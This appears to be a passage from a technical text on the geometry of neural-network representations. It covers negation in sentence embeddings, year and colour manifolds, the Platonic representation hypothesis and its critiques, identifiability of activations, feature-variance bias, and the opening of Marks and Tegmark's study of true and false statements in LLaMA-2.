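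Ordinary language models have a similar problem. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, compared Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, OLMo and OpenELM with two older models for comparing sentences, SimCSE and Sentence-BERT. They generated sentences from 1,200 words, then changed them by swapping in a synonym or an opposite, or by adding a negation. They expected large angles between the sentence vectors when an opposite or a negation flipped the meaning, but none of the models clearly showed this. They suggest that the sentences had too many words in common for a single change to matter much.

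### Word overlap

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested that explanation by controlling the overlap, defined as the number of tokens two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. If each word is one token, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share four of five distinct tokens, so their overlap is 0.8. In Frias's examples, the average overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements.

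Frias first compared these reversals and restatements using 20 original statements and nine configurations of sentence-embedding models. The reversal moved the vector less than the restatement in all 180 cases, by a factor of between 2.6 and 10.3. But in 36 further comparisons, where the two had about the same overlap with the original, the reversal moved the vector more in 29.

The models' similarity scores therefore reflect negation to some extent, but overlap affects them much more. With overlap held constant, cosine similarity separated pairs with the same meaning from pairs with opposite meanings with an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.82, depending on the model and task. It separated high-overlap pairs from low-overlap pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.975. The texts all come from one project, and there were only ten pairs of each kind per task, so the exact numbers could easily change with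 other texts.

Controlling for word overlap shows whether a model registers negation at all. But the claim that sentences with similar meaning are close together is about the sentences people actually write, where a negation usually shares most of its words with the original. The comparison without the control is therefore a fair test of what the models' distances measure, though not of what information the models contain.

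Overlap doesn't explain everything, either. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, another sentence-embedding model. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave two versions with a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98. In this one example, the contradictory pair scored as more similar, although overlap was high in both pairs.

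### Why negation has so little weight

The training objective is probably a large part of why models place a statement close to its negation. Engineers usually train sentence-embedding models to place matching texts, such as a question and a page that answers it, close together and other texts farther away. Most of the other texts are about something else, so a model can usually separate them by topic without representing negation. This can even be desirable for search, because someone who wants to know whether polar bear DNA helps fight obesity will also want to read articles that deny it. Ordinary language models are trained to predict the next token instead, but a statement and its negation are often followed by text on the same topic.

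The information about negation is still in the vectors. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so Cao could measure how much each coordinate helped to place paraphrases closer than negations. If T is a text, P its paraphrase and N its negation, the contribution of coordinate k is

vₖ = TₖPₖ / (‖T‖‖P‖) − TₖNₖ / (‖T‖‖N‖)

Cao averaged this over a set of examples and gave more weight to the coordinates with higher averages. Weights learned from only 200 examples raised the eight models' average score on SemAntoNeg from 59% to 74%, measured on other examples. Weights learned from the STS Benchmark helped less and lowered the correlation with people's ratings by about one point. As with the learned transform for photographs, the vectors contain information that the ordinary distances between them don't fully reflect.

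*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found the same in the text encoder of a model that matches pictures with text. Subtracting the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" gave similar directions for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. The difference was also fairly large, at 31% of an embedding's length. The encoder therefore represents "not" consistently, and the failure comes from using similarity scores to read it.

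### Years on a bent curve

Years, dates and colours have intermediate values, unlike a yes-or-no relation such as negation, so there is reason to expect their points to be arranged smoothly. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied how language models arrange such values. A *manifold* is a shape that looks flat when we zoom in far enough, such as a curve or the surface of a ball.

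Their clearest example is the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Following earlier work by Engels and colleagues, they isolated the part of each activation vector that represents the year. To do this, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. They then rescaled each result to length 1.

The years lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. To find their positions on it, the researchers linked every point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through these links from 1900 to each year. The resulting order almost exactly matched the calendar (Spearman rank correlation above 0.99).

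Recent years were spaced farther apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues therefore tried a different conceptual distance, based on log(2019 − year), choosing 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. On this scale, the step from 1990 to 1999 is almost five times as long as the step from 1900 to 1909. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on this scale.

They chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed, which weakens the evidence. If points lie on a curve in the right order, the scale can always be stretched to make the fit perfect. This scale is more convincing than an arbitrary one because its formula is simple and the only date in it comes from outside the data. But the results for years don't show that distance follows the ordinary calendar, in which every year has the same length.

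### From cosine similarity to length along the curve

Modell and colleagues explain when length along a curve will match conceptual distance. They describe a concept as a set of values with a distance d between each pair, such as the number of years between two dates. Each value z has a vector φ(z) of length 1, different values have different vectors, and φ changes continuously with z. These conditions alone guarantee that the vectors form a shape with the same connections as the concept. A line of years becomes a curve and a cycle of dates becomes a closed loop, but both may be bent or stretched.

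The second assumption is about distance. For values that are close together, cosine similarity has to be a smooth function g of the squared conceptual distance, and it has to fall as that distance grows from zero. Because both vectors have length 1 and g(0) = 1, the theorem then takes two lines:

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d², so a short step has length of about √(−2g′(0)) · d

Adding up short steps gives: length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × conceptual length

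Suppose the cosine between nearby years d apart is 1 − 0.005d². Then g′(0) is −0.005, the constant is √0.01 = 0.1, and the curve gets 1 longer every ten years, however much it bends. This formula only has to hold for nearby years, because the length of the whole curve is the sum of the lengths of short steps.

The theorem doesn't show that any particular network meets the second assumption. The years in GPT-2 don't meet it if d is the number of years between them, because the constant would have to be larger for recent years than for early ones.

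### Why the straight line can still mislead

The induced distance is the length of the straight line between two points, not the length along the curve. Suppose the years 1900 to 1999 are evenly spaced around five sixths of a circle with radius 1. The distance from 1900 to 1999 is 5.2 along the curve but only 1 in a straight line. The straight line from 1900 to 1950 is about 1.9, so 1900 is closer to 1999 than to 1950. The years are in order and each has the right neighbours, but the straight-line distances between years far apart don't match the time between them.

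Modell and colleagues gave an OpenAI text-embedding model all the dates in a year, from "1st January" to "31st December". The vectors formed a rough loop, and distances along the loop had a 0.97 correlation with distances around the calendar. For dates far apart, however, cosine similarity did not consistently follow calendar distance.

Colour names in the same model also formed a rough loop, in the order of the colour wheel (red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red). The match with distance around the wheel was weaker, even though the researchers had removed pale colours, very bright colours, and names shared with fruits or gemstones.

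Bending may help the network because a linear readout along a curve of years can be highest in the 1950s and lower on both sides, which lets the next layer pick out a decade in a single linear step. If the years lay on a straight line, the readout could only rise or fall steadily from 1900 to 1999. Plots can hide these bends. Earlier plots of days and months in Mistral 7B looked like flat circles, but Modell and colleagues found that the points also rise and fall along a third principal component.

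For dates and colours, the researchers kept only the first few principal components, because they generally had to do this to match a simple conceptual distance. The components they left out often had clear structure of their own, so they were not just noise. In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah had suggested that the later components may be essential to getting the distances right. The good fits therefore apply to selected parts of the vectors, while the induced distance in the full space also includes everything the researchers removed.

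Length along a curve is underestimated if the route uses a link in the network of neighbours that jumps across a gap. Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand. Researchers also need to start with a plausible conceptual distance. This is easy for years and dates, but there is no agreed formula for the distance between two emotions.

### Comparing distances with a model's own word associations

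For most words there is no calendar or colour wheel to compare with, but researchers can ask a language model which words it treats as related. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, did this with 5,000 common English nouns and eight models of between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used two tasks from psychology:

- In *forced choice*, the model saw a word with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 rounds, each word appeared once with every other word.
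- In *free association*, the model saw a word and wrote five words that came to mind. The researchers repeated this 126 times for each word.

The two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials. Two words counted as similar if they led to similar patterns of answers. The researchers also centred the activation vectors at each layer and computed their cosine similarities. They then correlated the two kinds of similarity across pairs of words, and did the same with several other sources.

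| Source of similarities | Correlation with activations | Shared among the five nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| Other seven language models' activations | 0.74 | 51% |
| Model's own forced choices | 0.43 | 20% |
| FastText (an older set of word vectors) | 0.20 | 15% |
| Model's own free associations | 0.18 | 18% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 16% |

A correlation of 0.43 means that forced choices account for about 18% of the variation in cosine similarity. Typically, only one of a word's five nearest neighbours in activation space is also among its five nearest by forced choice, though this is far more than the roughly one in a thousand expected by chance.

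Some of the gap comes from the tasks. In free association a model can answer with any word, so two related words may share few answers, which makes the similarities between them noisy. Schiekiera and colleagues think this is why free association did so much worse. Forced choices are noisy too, since the model compared each word with each of the others only once per starting word. This noise made perfect agreement impossible, so 0.43 probably understates the true relationship.

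The high agreement between models shows that their distances aren't arbitrary, but models that learn from similar text could also share patterns that have little to do with meaning, such as the effects of word frequency. When the researchers predicted similarities for words they had held back, FastText, BERT and the other models' activations together explained 57% of the variation. Adding the model's own answers from both tasks raised this only to 59%.

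The match with forced choices also depended on the text around the word. When the prompt focused on the word itself, for example by asking what it means, the match was best about 30% of the way through the network. When the researchers averaged each word's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences, the match was best at about 72%, and the average correlation fell from around 0.45 to 0.35.

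## Does the training task fix the distances?

In the word-association study, the similarities between nouns matched much better across the eight language models than they matched each model's own answers. If distance reflects meaning, we'd expect networks to have similar distances, since the nouns' meanings don't depend on the model. But if training only partly determines the distances, two networks can do the same task equally well and still place different inputs close together.

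### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on the same similarities between inputs, and that these similarities reflect the statistics of the world itself. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Here the shadows are the photographs and sentences that networks learn from.

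To measure agreement, they used the overlap between two networks' nearest neighbours. For each input i, we find its k nearest neighbours in network A and its k nearest in network B. The score is the share they have in common, averaged over all inputs:

overlap = average over i of |A_k(i) ∩ B_k(i)| / k

An image network and a language model can't process the same input, so the researchers gave one a picture and the other its caption. Suppose there are six captioned photographs, of a husky, a wolf, a cat, a bus, a truck and a snowy hill, and k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, is 2. If the husky photograph's nearest neighbours are the wolf and the snowy hill, and its caption's are the wolf and the cat, the overlap for the husky is 1/2. Random neighbours would overlap by k/(n − 1) on average, which is 2/5 here, so 1/2 is only slightly above chance. The score ignores how far away the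 neighbours are. The wolf could move to twice the distance without changing the score, as long as it stayed among the nearest two.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks by the ten nearest neighbours each network gave to 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that did well on more of 19 classification tasks agreed more with one another. They then compared image networks with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image networks. The highest score was 0.16, which means the two models shared on average about 1.6 of the ten neighbours, when chance alone would give 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

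The result also depends on which vectors we compare. They averaged each caption's vectors over all its tokens and reported the best-matching pair of layers. When they used only the last token's vector, they found no strong sign of agreement.

### When training does determine distance

For one idealised kind of training, Huh and colleagues showed mathematically that the task does determine the distances. In *contrastive learning*, a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. If f(a) is the network's vector for observation a, the best possible network satisfies

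f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c, where PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) )

Here c is a constant, and PMI (pointwise mutual information) compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If two colours each fill 10% of positions in a set of pictures, they should be neighbours 1% of the time by chance. If they are neighbours 4% of the time, their PMI is log 4, or 1.39.

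The squared distance follows directly, because the constants cancel:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = PMI(a, a) + PMI(b, b) − 2 PMI(a, b)

Here the same network produces both vectors in the product, so we can't rescale them to change the distances without changing any prediction, as we could with the films. We can still rotate all the vectors, but that doesn't change the distances. If every picture and every sentence also corresponds to exactly one event in the world, the two kinds of data have the same co-occurrence statistics, so an image network and a text network should end up with the same distances.

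Real data don't meet that last condition. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that longer, more detailed captions raised the overlap between language models and image networks, as we'd expect if missing information limits agreement. The theorem also ties distance to how often things occur together, which isn't the same as similarity in meaning, since opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often appear together.

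For colours, co-occurrence and likeness do seem to match. The researchers computed the PMI of colours that appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and used the results to map the colours in three dimensions. They made similar maps from two language models' vectors for 20 colour words. All the maps roughly resembled a standard colour space designed to match human perception.

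### Correcting the overlap score for chance

A high agreement score can have causes other than a shared arrangement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two that grow with the size of the network.

One cause is the number of coordinates in the activation vectors. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities in one network with those in another. Its expected score is above zero even for unrelated random vectors, and it rises with the ratio of coordinates to inputs. In the original comparison, that ratio was as high as eight. The other cause is the number of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 32-layer networks have 1,024, so the best pair tends to score higher in the deeper networks even if every match is due to chance.

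Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They repeated the whole analysis on the shuffled data many times, including the choice of the best layers, and found the score τ that shuffled data would exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A perfect match still scores 1. They applied this score to 204 pairs of image and language models, then measured how strongly agreement correlated with the language models' ability.

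| Measure of agreement | Correlation with ability, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (all pairwise similarities) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After correction, the trend in neighbours remained, but most of the trend in overall geometry disappeared. A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby pairs showed no agreement once corrected. So the networks increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*. It is much weaker than the claim that distance measures meaning, which requires comparable distances.

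Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,023 are the nearest 1%, and in a collection this small the nearest caption may not be very similar. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures as test cases but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million others. The overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest.

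They illustrate the problem with a photograph of a car. In a large enough collection, the image network finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same model of car in any pose. Both sets of neighbours are reasonable, but they don't overlap.

Part of this drop is expected, because sharing ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than sharing ten out of a thousand. The score was still far above chance, and it held steady when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection. But the stricter test can't explain the whole drop, because pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement in the larger collections. Image and language models seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

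Koepke and colleagues also reported that agreement stopped rising with the newest language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the rise continues if the captions are clean and informative, so poor captions may explain why Koepke and colleagues saw it stop. Even with better captions, agreement between image and language models remained well below agreement between models of the same kind.

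The evidence also conflicts on what happens when one picture can have several captions. Koepke and colleagues found that allowing several captions lowered the overlap, and they attribute the drop partly to the measure itself. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) used several matches for each picture or caption and reported agreement on subtle distinctions that people also make.

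Another test compares networks by the *minimum spanning tree* of the whole collection, which connects all the points using links with the smallest possible total length. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the tests in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) showed that larger models' trees shared more links, but this trend weakened when the shared links also had to be similar in length. This again suggests that networks agree more on which inputs belong together than on the distances between them.

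The best recent evidence for agreement on geometry concerns a different set of vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives each word the direction in a hidden layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. After a single rotation, these directions approximately matched between language and image models. When the researchers rotated a text-only model's vector for a word and added it to a vision-language model's representation of part of a picture, the model's output named a different object there. Since rotations preserve distances, this is stronger evidence of shared geometry than shared neighbours are. But the vectors describe how to change a model's output, so the result doesn't show that two photographs are as far apart as their captions.

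### Nearly the same outputs, different neighbours

The distances in contrastive learning are fixed because one network produces both vectors in each product. Classifiers and language models have a separate learned vector for each possible answer, as in the next-word formula exp(h(x)·γ(y)). If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, one model's activation vectors are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. The Mahalanobis distances between activation vectors are then the same in both models, but the Euclidean distances can differ.

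In practice, two trained models' predictions never match exactly, and a near match guarantees much less. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close even when no linear transformation comes close to turning one model's activation vectors into the other's.

A version of their construction fits on a square. Suppose two networks sort photographs into four categories, and every photograph in a category has the same activation vector:

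| Category | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Ship | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Suppose each category's answer vector has length ρ and points in the same direction as the vectors for its photographs. When ρ increases from 3 to 10, the probability each network assigns to the right answer rises from 0.91 to above 0.9999. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions falls from 0.13 to 0.0005, where 0 means the predictions are identical.

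The activation vectors haven't changed. In the first network, cats are 1.41 from dogs and 2 from ships, and in the second the two distances are swapped. No linear transformation can turn one arrangement into the other, because cats and ships point in opposite directions in the first network and at right angles in the second. Whitening doesn't make the distances match either, because both sets of points already vary equally in every direction.

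Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs like this. As they increased ρ from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001.

They also trained an image classifier several times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with only two numbers in the final activation vector. Trucks and cars were always neighbours, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), and their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This shows that equally good networks can have different neighbours, but it isn't a clean example of the theorem, because the divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, far from zero. Two coordinates also leave little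 room for ten categories, so some categories have to be neighbours even if they aren't similar.

The theorem works because the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely answers. For a cat photograph, the first network in the square example ranks "dog" above "ship" and the second does the reverse, but this hardly matters when both probabilities are tiny. The logarithms of those probabilities still differ a great deal. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a stricter measure, the *log-likelihood variance distance*. For each answer y, one part of it is

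standard deviation over inputs x of [ log p(y|x) / s_y − log p′(y|x) / s′_y ]

Here p and p′ are the two models' probabilities, and s_y is the standard deviation of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x), where y₀ is a fixed reference answer. The full measure takes the largest of several such terms, some computed over answers instead of inputs. In the simulated pairs, this measure stayed at about 1.32 while the ordinary divergence fell almost to zero.

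Small values of this measure do guarantee similar activation vectors. If the measure is at most ε and the vectors have M coordinates, the dissimilarity between the two models' vectors is at most 2Mε, where 0 means that they match up to certain linear transformations. But the bound is informative only if 2Mε is below 1, so with 4,096 coordinates ε would have to be below about 0.00012. The measure was about 1.55 for the CIFAR-10 networks. Even a dissimilarity of 0 allows some stretching of the axes, so the guarantee doesn't fix Euclidean distance.

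Training may fix the distances more tightly than the guarantee does. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 256 units per layer on a simple task with two-dimensional inputs. Wider networks were closer to one another in both predictions and activation vectors, which agrees with the finding that more capable networks share more neighbours.

Training probably constrains distances more in language models than in the networks in the square example. A photograph of a cat has one correct label, so the labels don't require a network to place cats near dogs. After "I forgot to feed the", both "cat" and "dog" are likely, and an accurate model has to give both a reasonable probability. Still, most of the vocabulary is very unlikely after any given text, and errors in how the model ranks those words barely increase its training loss.

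### Easy features dominate the distances

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* describes a small network trained to answer two questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular number was 1, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other numbers was odd. The network answered both equally well, but the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in its activations just before the outputs, and the hard answer for about 5%. This gap can't be explained by the easy answer being more useful, because the two answers were statistically independent, each had its own output, and only a linear readout remained for either question.

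We can work out what these shares do to distances. Let V be the total variance of the activation vectors, and let s be the share explained by a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" half the time. Then the average squared distance is

- 2V(1 − s) for two inputs with the same value
- 2V(1 + s) for two inputs with different values

For the easy answer, s is 0.5, so the average squared distance between two inputs is three times as large when their easy answers differ as when they match. For the hard answer, s is 0.05, so the average squared distance is only about 11% larger when the answers differ. Two inputs with different hard answers will therefore often be closer together than two with the same hard answer, even though the network always distinguishes the two answers.

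Principal component analysis has the same bias. When the researchers kept only the two leading components of the activations, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard question.

The network used the hard feature despite its low variance. Adding the right vector to the activations reversed the network's hard answers without affecting the easy ones, and this took a smaller change than reversing the easy answers. But the low variance did matter when the researchers trained a new classifier on these activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. If both features were highly predictive, the classifier relied more on the easy one.

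Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy answer almost at once, but the variance explained by that answer kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. So the distances were quite different at different times in training, even when accuracy on the easy question was the same. The rest of the imbalance comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. "Exactly one of X and Y" can be computed as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and these lead to different intermediate results. The researchers therefore also counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant numbers. This closed the gap if the network had learned the hard question first.

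Other experiments in the same paper show that difficulty isn't the only influence:

| Network and task | What took up more variance |
|---|---|
| Small networks, common and rare features | Features present in 50% of the data, compared with 10% |
| Transformers that give several answers in a row | Answers given earlier |
| Transformers answering questions about sentences | Which noun has a given role, compared with whether it is singular or plural |
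| Simple convolutional networks, single objects | Colour, compared with shape |
| ResNets, the same pictures | Shape, compared with colour |

The last two rows show that the network's design can reverse the result with the same pictures and task. ResNets, which add each block's input to its output, still learned colour first. The reversal also disappeared when the pictures had three objects and the questions had only two possible answers. So we can't assume the easiest feature dominates in every network, but in each of these cases something other than the feature's usefulness affected the distances.

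This makes comparisons between networks misleading. *Representational similarity analysis* measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each of two networks, then correlates the two lists of distances. Lampinen and colleagues report that a network that answered both questions looked very similar to one that answered only the easy question and very different from one that answered only the hard question. Networks trained on the same hard questions sometimes looked less similar to each other than to networks that answered easy questions about the same inputs. The original experiments used Euclidean distance, and cosine distance gave similar results.

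### Computing on encrypted numbers

The hard feature had little effect on distance, but a linear readout could still find it. Lampinen and colleagues use *homomorphic encryption* to show that a system can compute with information that neither distances nor a simple readout would reveal. This kind of encryption allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, and only someone with the key can read the result.

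A simplified version of a scheme published by Marten van Dijk and colleagues in 2010 shows how this works. The key is a secret odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, we choose random whole numbers q and r, with r small, and compute

c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt c, we divide it by p and take the remainder. The bit is 0 if the remainder is even and 1 if it is odd. Suppose p is 101, and we encrypt three bits:

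| Bit | r | q | Encrypted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 57 | 5,763 |
| 1 | 4 | 57 | 5,766 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 1,217 |

The encrypted 0 is only 3 away from one encrypted 1, while the two encrypted 1s are 4,549 apart. The distances mostly reflect the random number q, but we can still calculate with the encrypted bits. Adding 5,763 and 1,217 gives 6,980, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 101. The remainder is odd, so the answer is 1, which is correct for 0 + 1. We can find whether the sum of several bits is odd, the hard question in the experiment, by adding their encrypted versions, and whether they are all 1 by multiplying them. Full schemes can carry out any calculation built from these steps, as long as they keep the random part of the remainder from growing too large.

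This shows only that such a network is possible, and no one has found a trained network that works this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar limits may push brains and networks towards simpler formats. A classifier also couldn't keep its answer encrypted all the way through, because its last step is a linear readout. But producing correct outputs doesn't by itself require earlier layers to place inputs with the same meaning close together.

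If the training task doesn't fix the distances, we need another explanation for why they are as similar across networks as they are. Huh and colleagues suggest three: fewer arrangements work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best arrangement, and training favours simple solutions. Lampinen and colleagues raise the possibility that this similarity overstates how much networks have in common, because they mostly share their easiest features, and these dominate any comparison of distances.

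The drop in overlap between image and language models fits the second explanation, if broad categories are the easy features and finer distinctions are the hard ones. But that explanation doesn't account for why networks trained on the same kind of data still share neighbours among millions of candidates. Those networks often have similar designs, training data and tasks, so their agreement doesn't show that the task alone fixed the distances.

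## True and false statements in LLaMA-2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) produced the best-known picture of truth in language models. It shows two clouds of points, one of true statements and one of false ones, and was made from LLaMA-2, a family of models that Meta released with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. This separation was not guaranteed, because a network can rely on a feature that barely affects the distances between its activation vectors, as the small networks did with the hard question. Truth could easily have been such a feature, since changing one word can make a true statement false.

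### Short statements from fixed templates

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model represents truth in the same way for different topics. They therefore chose facts that the models had very probably learned, and generated most of their statements from templates:

| Dataset | Example | |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False |
| Negated city locations | The city of Paris is not in France. | False |
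| Spanish translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | False |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | True |
| "Larger" comparisons | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | False |
| "Smaller" comparisons | Fifty-two is smaller than ninety-one. | True |

Two more datasets joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

Each city appeared in one true statement and one false one. For the false one, the researchers picked a wrong country at random, in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Without this weighting, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have learned to detect the word instead of whether the statement was true.

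The number comparisons used only numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. With a wider range, the leading principal components mostly reflected the sizes of the numbers. The narrow range therefore made a clean split between true and false statements more likely.

Three further datasets, adapted from other researchers' work, had much more varied sentences. They covered companies, miscellaneous claims written by GPT-3, and factual recall.

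### Finding the layer and the token

To decide where to measure, Marks and Tegmark used *activation patching*, which copies an activation vector from one run of a model into another. They gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Then they repeated the Chicago run, replacing the residual-stream vector at one token and layer with the corresponding vector from the Toronto run. If the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE, the vector at that token and layer contained something that affected the answer.

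The researchers tried the swap at every token and layer and found three places where it mattered. The first was the name of the city, where the vector probably identifies the city. The second was the end of the prompt, where the vector already makes words such as "true" more likely. The third was the end of the statement, at its last word and full stop, where the researchers looked for a representation of truth. For the plots, they measured at the full stop, in the last layer where patching there still had a clear effect (layer 15 in the 13B model). In the 70B model, the full stop mattered for the city statements but not for the Spanish translations.

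For the plots, the models received each statement alone, without the examples or the question, so any separation between true and false statements can't come from an instruction to judge them.

### Two clouds, under favourable conditions

In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements from each templated dataset separated clearly along the first two principal components. PCA doesn't use labels, so this is stronger evidence than a probe's score. The result is also surprising because the city statements name hundreds of different places, yet truth accounted for more of the variation in activations at the full stop than most of the differences between those places did.

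True and false statements did not separate under all conditions. When the researchers measured at the last word instead of the full stop, statements sometimes grouped by that word, so those ending in "China" were close together whether they were true or false. The 7B model grouped number comparisons by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Early layers showed no useful structure, and statements joined with "and" separated into true and false several layers later than simple ones.

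Marks and Tegmark also published interactive plots made with an earlier model, the original LLaMA-13B. In these plots, the more varied datasets did not split into true and false clusters along their own leading components. The statements about companies, for example, follow three templates, and their two leading components mostly separated the statements by template. True and false statements about companies visibly separated when the researchers plotted them along the leading components of the city statements. The model's representations therefore contained information about truth, but it affected the distances between statements less than the wording did.

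Even in the clean plots, a statement's position varied with more than whether it was true. Within each cloud of number comparisons, the points were spread out according to the difference between the two numbers. The "and" statements that named the same country twice formed a separate group.

### Why "not" turns the axis

True statements separated from false ones among both the city statements and their negations, but along different axes. In the 13B model, the two axes pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were at right angles around layer 12, and lined up in later layers.

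Marks and Tegmark suggest that the vectors also contain a second feature, such as whether the city and the country are closely associated. Association goes with truth in "Paris is in France" but against it in "Paris is not in France". Suppose truth contributes t or −t to the vector and association contributes a or −a, at right angles to truth:

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | t | a |
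| Paris is in Japan | −t | −a |
| Paris is not in Japan | t | −a |
| Paris is not in France | −t | a |

The line from false to true then runs along (t, a) for plain statements and along (t, −a) for negated ones. The cosine of the angle between these lines is

(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

It is near −1 if association dominates, 0 if the two features are equally strong, and near 1 if truth dominates. The order across the layers is what we'd expect if the model represents association first and truth later. Number comparisons showed a similar change with model size. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" comparisons in the 13B model, but in a common direction in the 70B model. For these comparisons, the second feature might be whether the first number is larger.

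In the same table, "Paris is in France" is 2a from the true statement "Paris is not in Japan" and 2t from the false statement "Paris is not in France". When association is stronger than truth, the true statement is therefore closer to its denial than to the other true statement. The word "not" would add the same further difference in both cases.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found the same dependence on depth in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. It ranked them correctly in the middle layers. Studies of different layers can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Later accounts of negation use two dimensions for truth instead of one.

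### The difference of means

Marks and Tegmark compared ways of finding a truth direction from labelled statements. The simplest subtracts the average vector of the false statements, μ₋, from the average vector of the true ones, μ₊:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

They call a probe that scores statements along this direction a *mass-mean probe*. The more common method, *logistic regression*, adjusts a probe's weights until its predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If a flat boundary can separate the two groups, logistic regression tends towards the one with the widest gap on either side.

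A small example shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose truth moves a point along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature of strength s moves it along (1, 1). True statements are then at (1 + s, s) and false ones at (−1 + s, s), with s spread evenly between −2 and 2. Their averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along the truth direction. But a probe that uses only the first coordinate gets a quarter of the statements wrong, because the unrelated feature also changes that coordinate.

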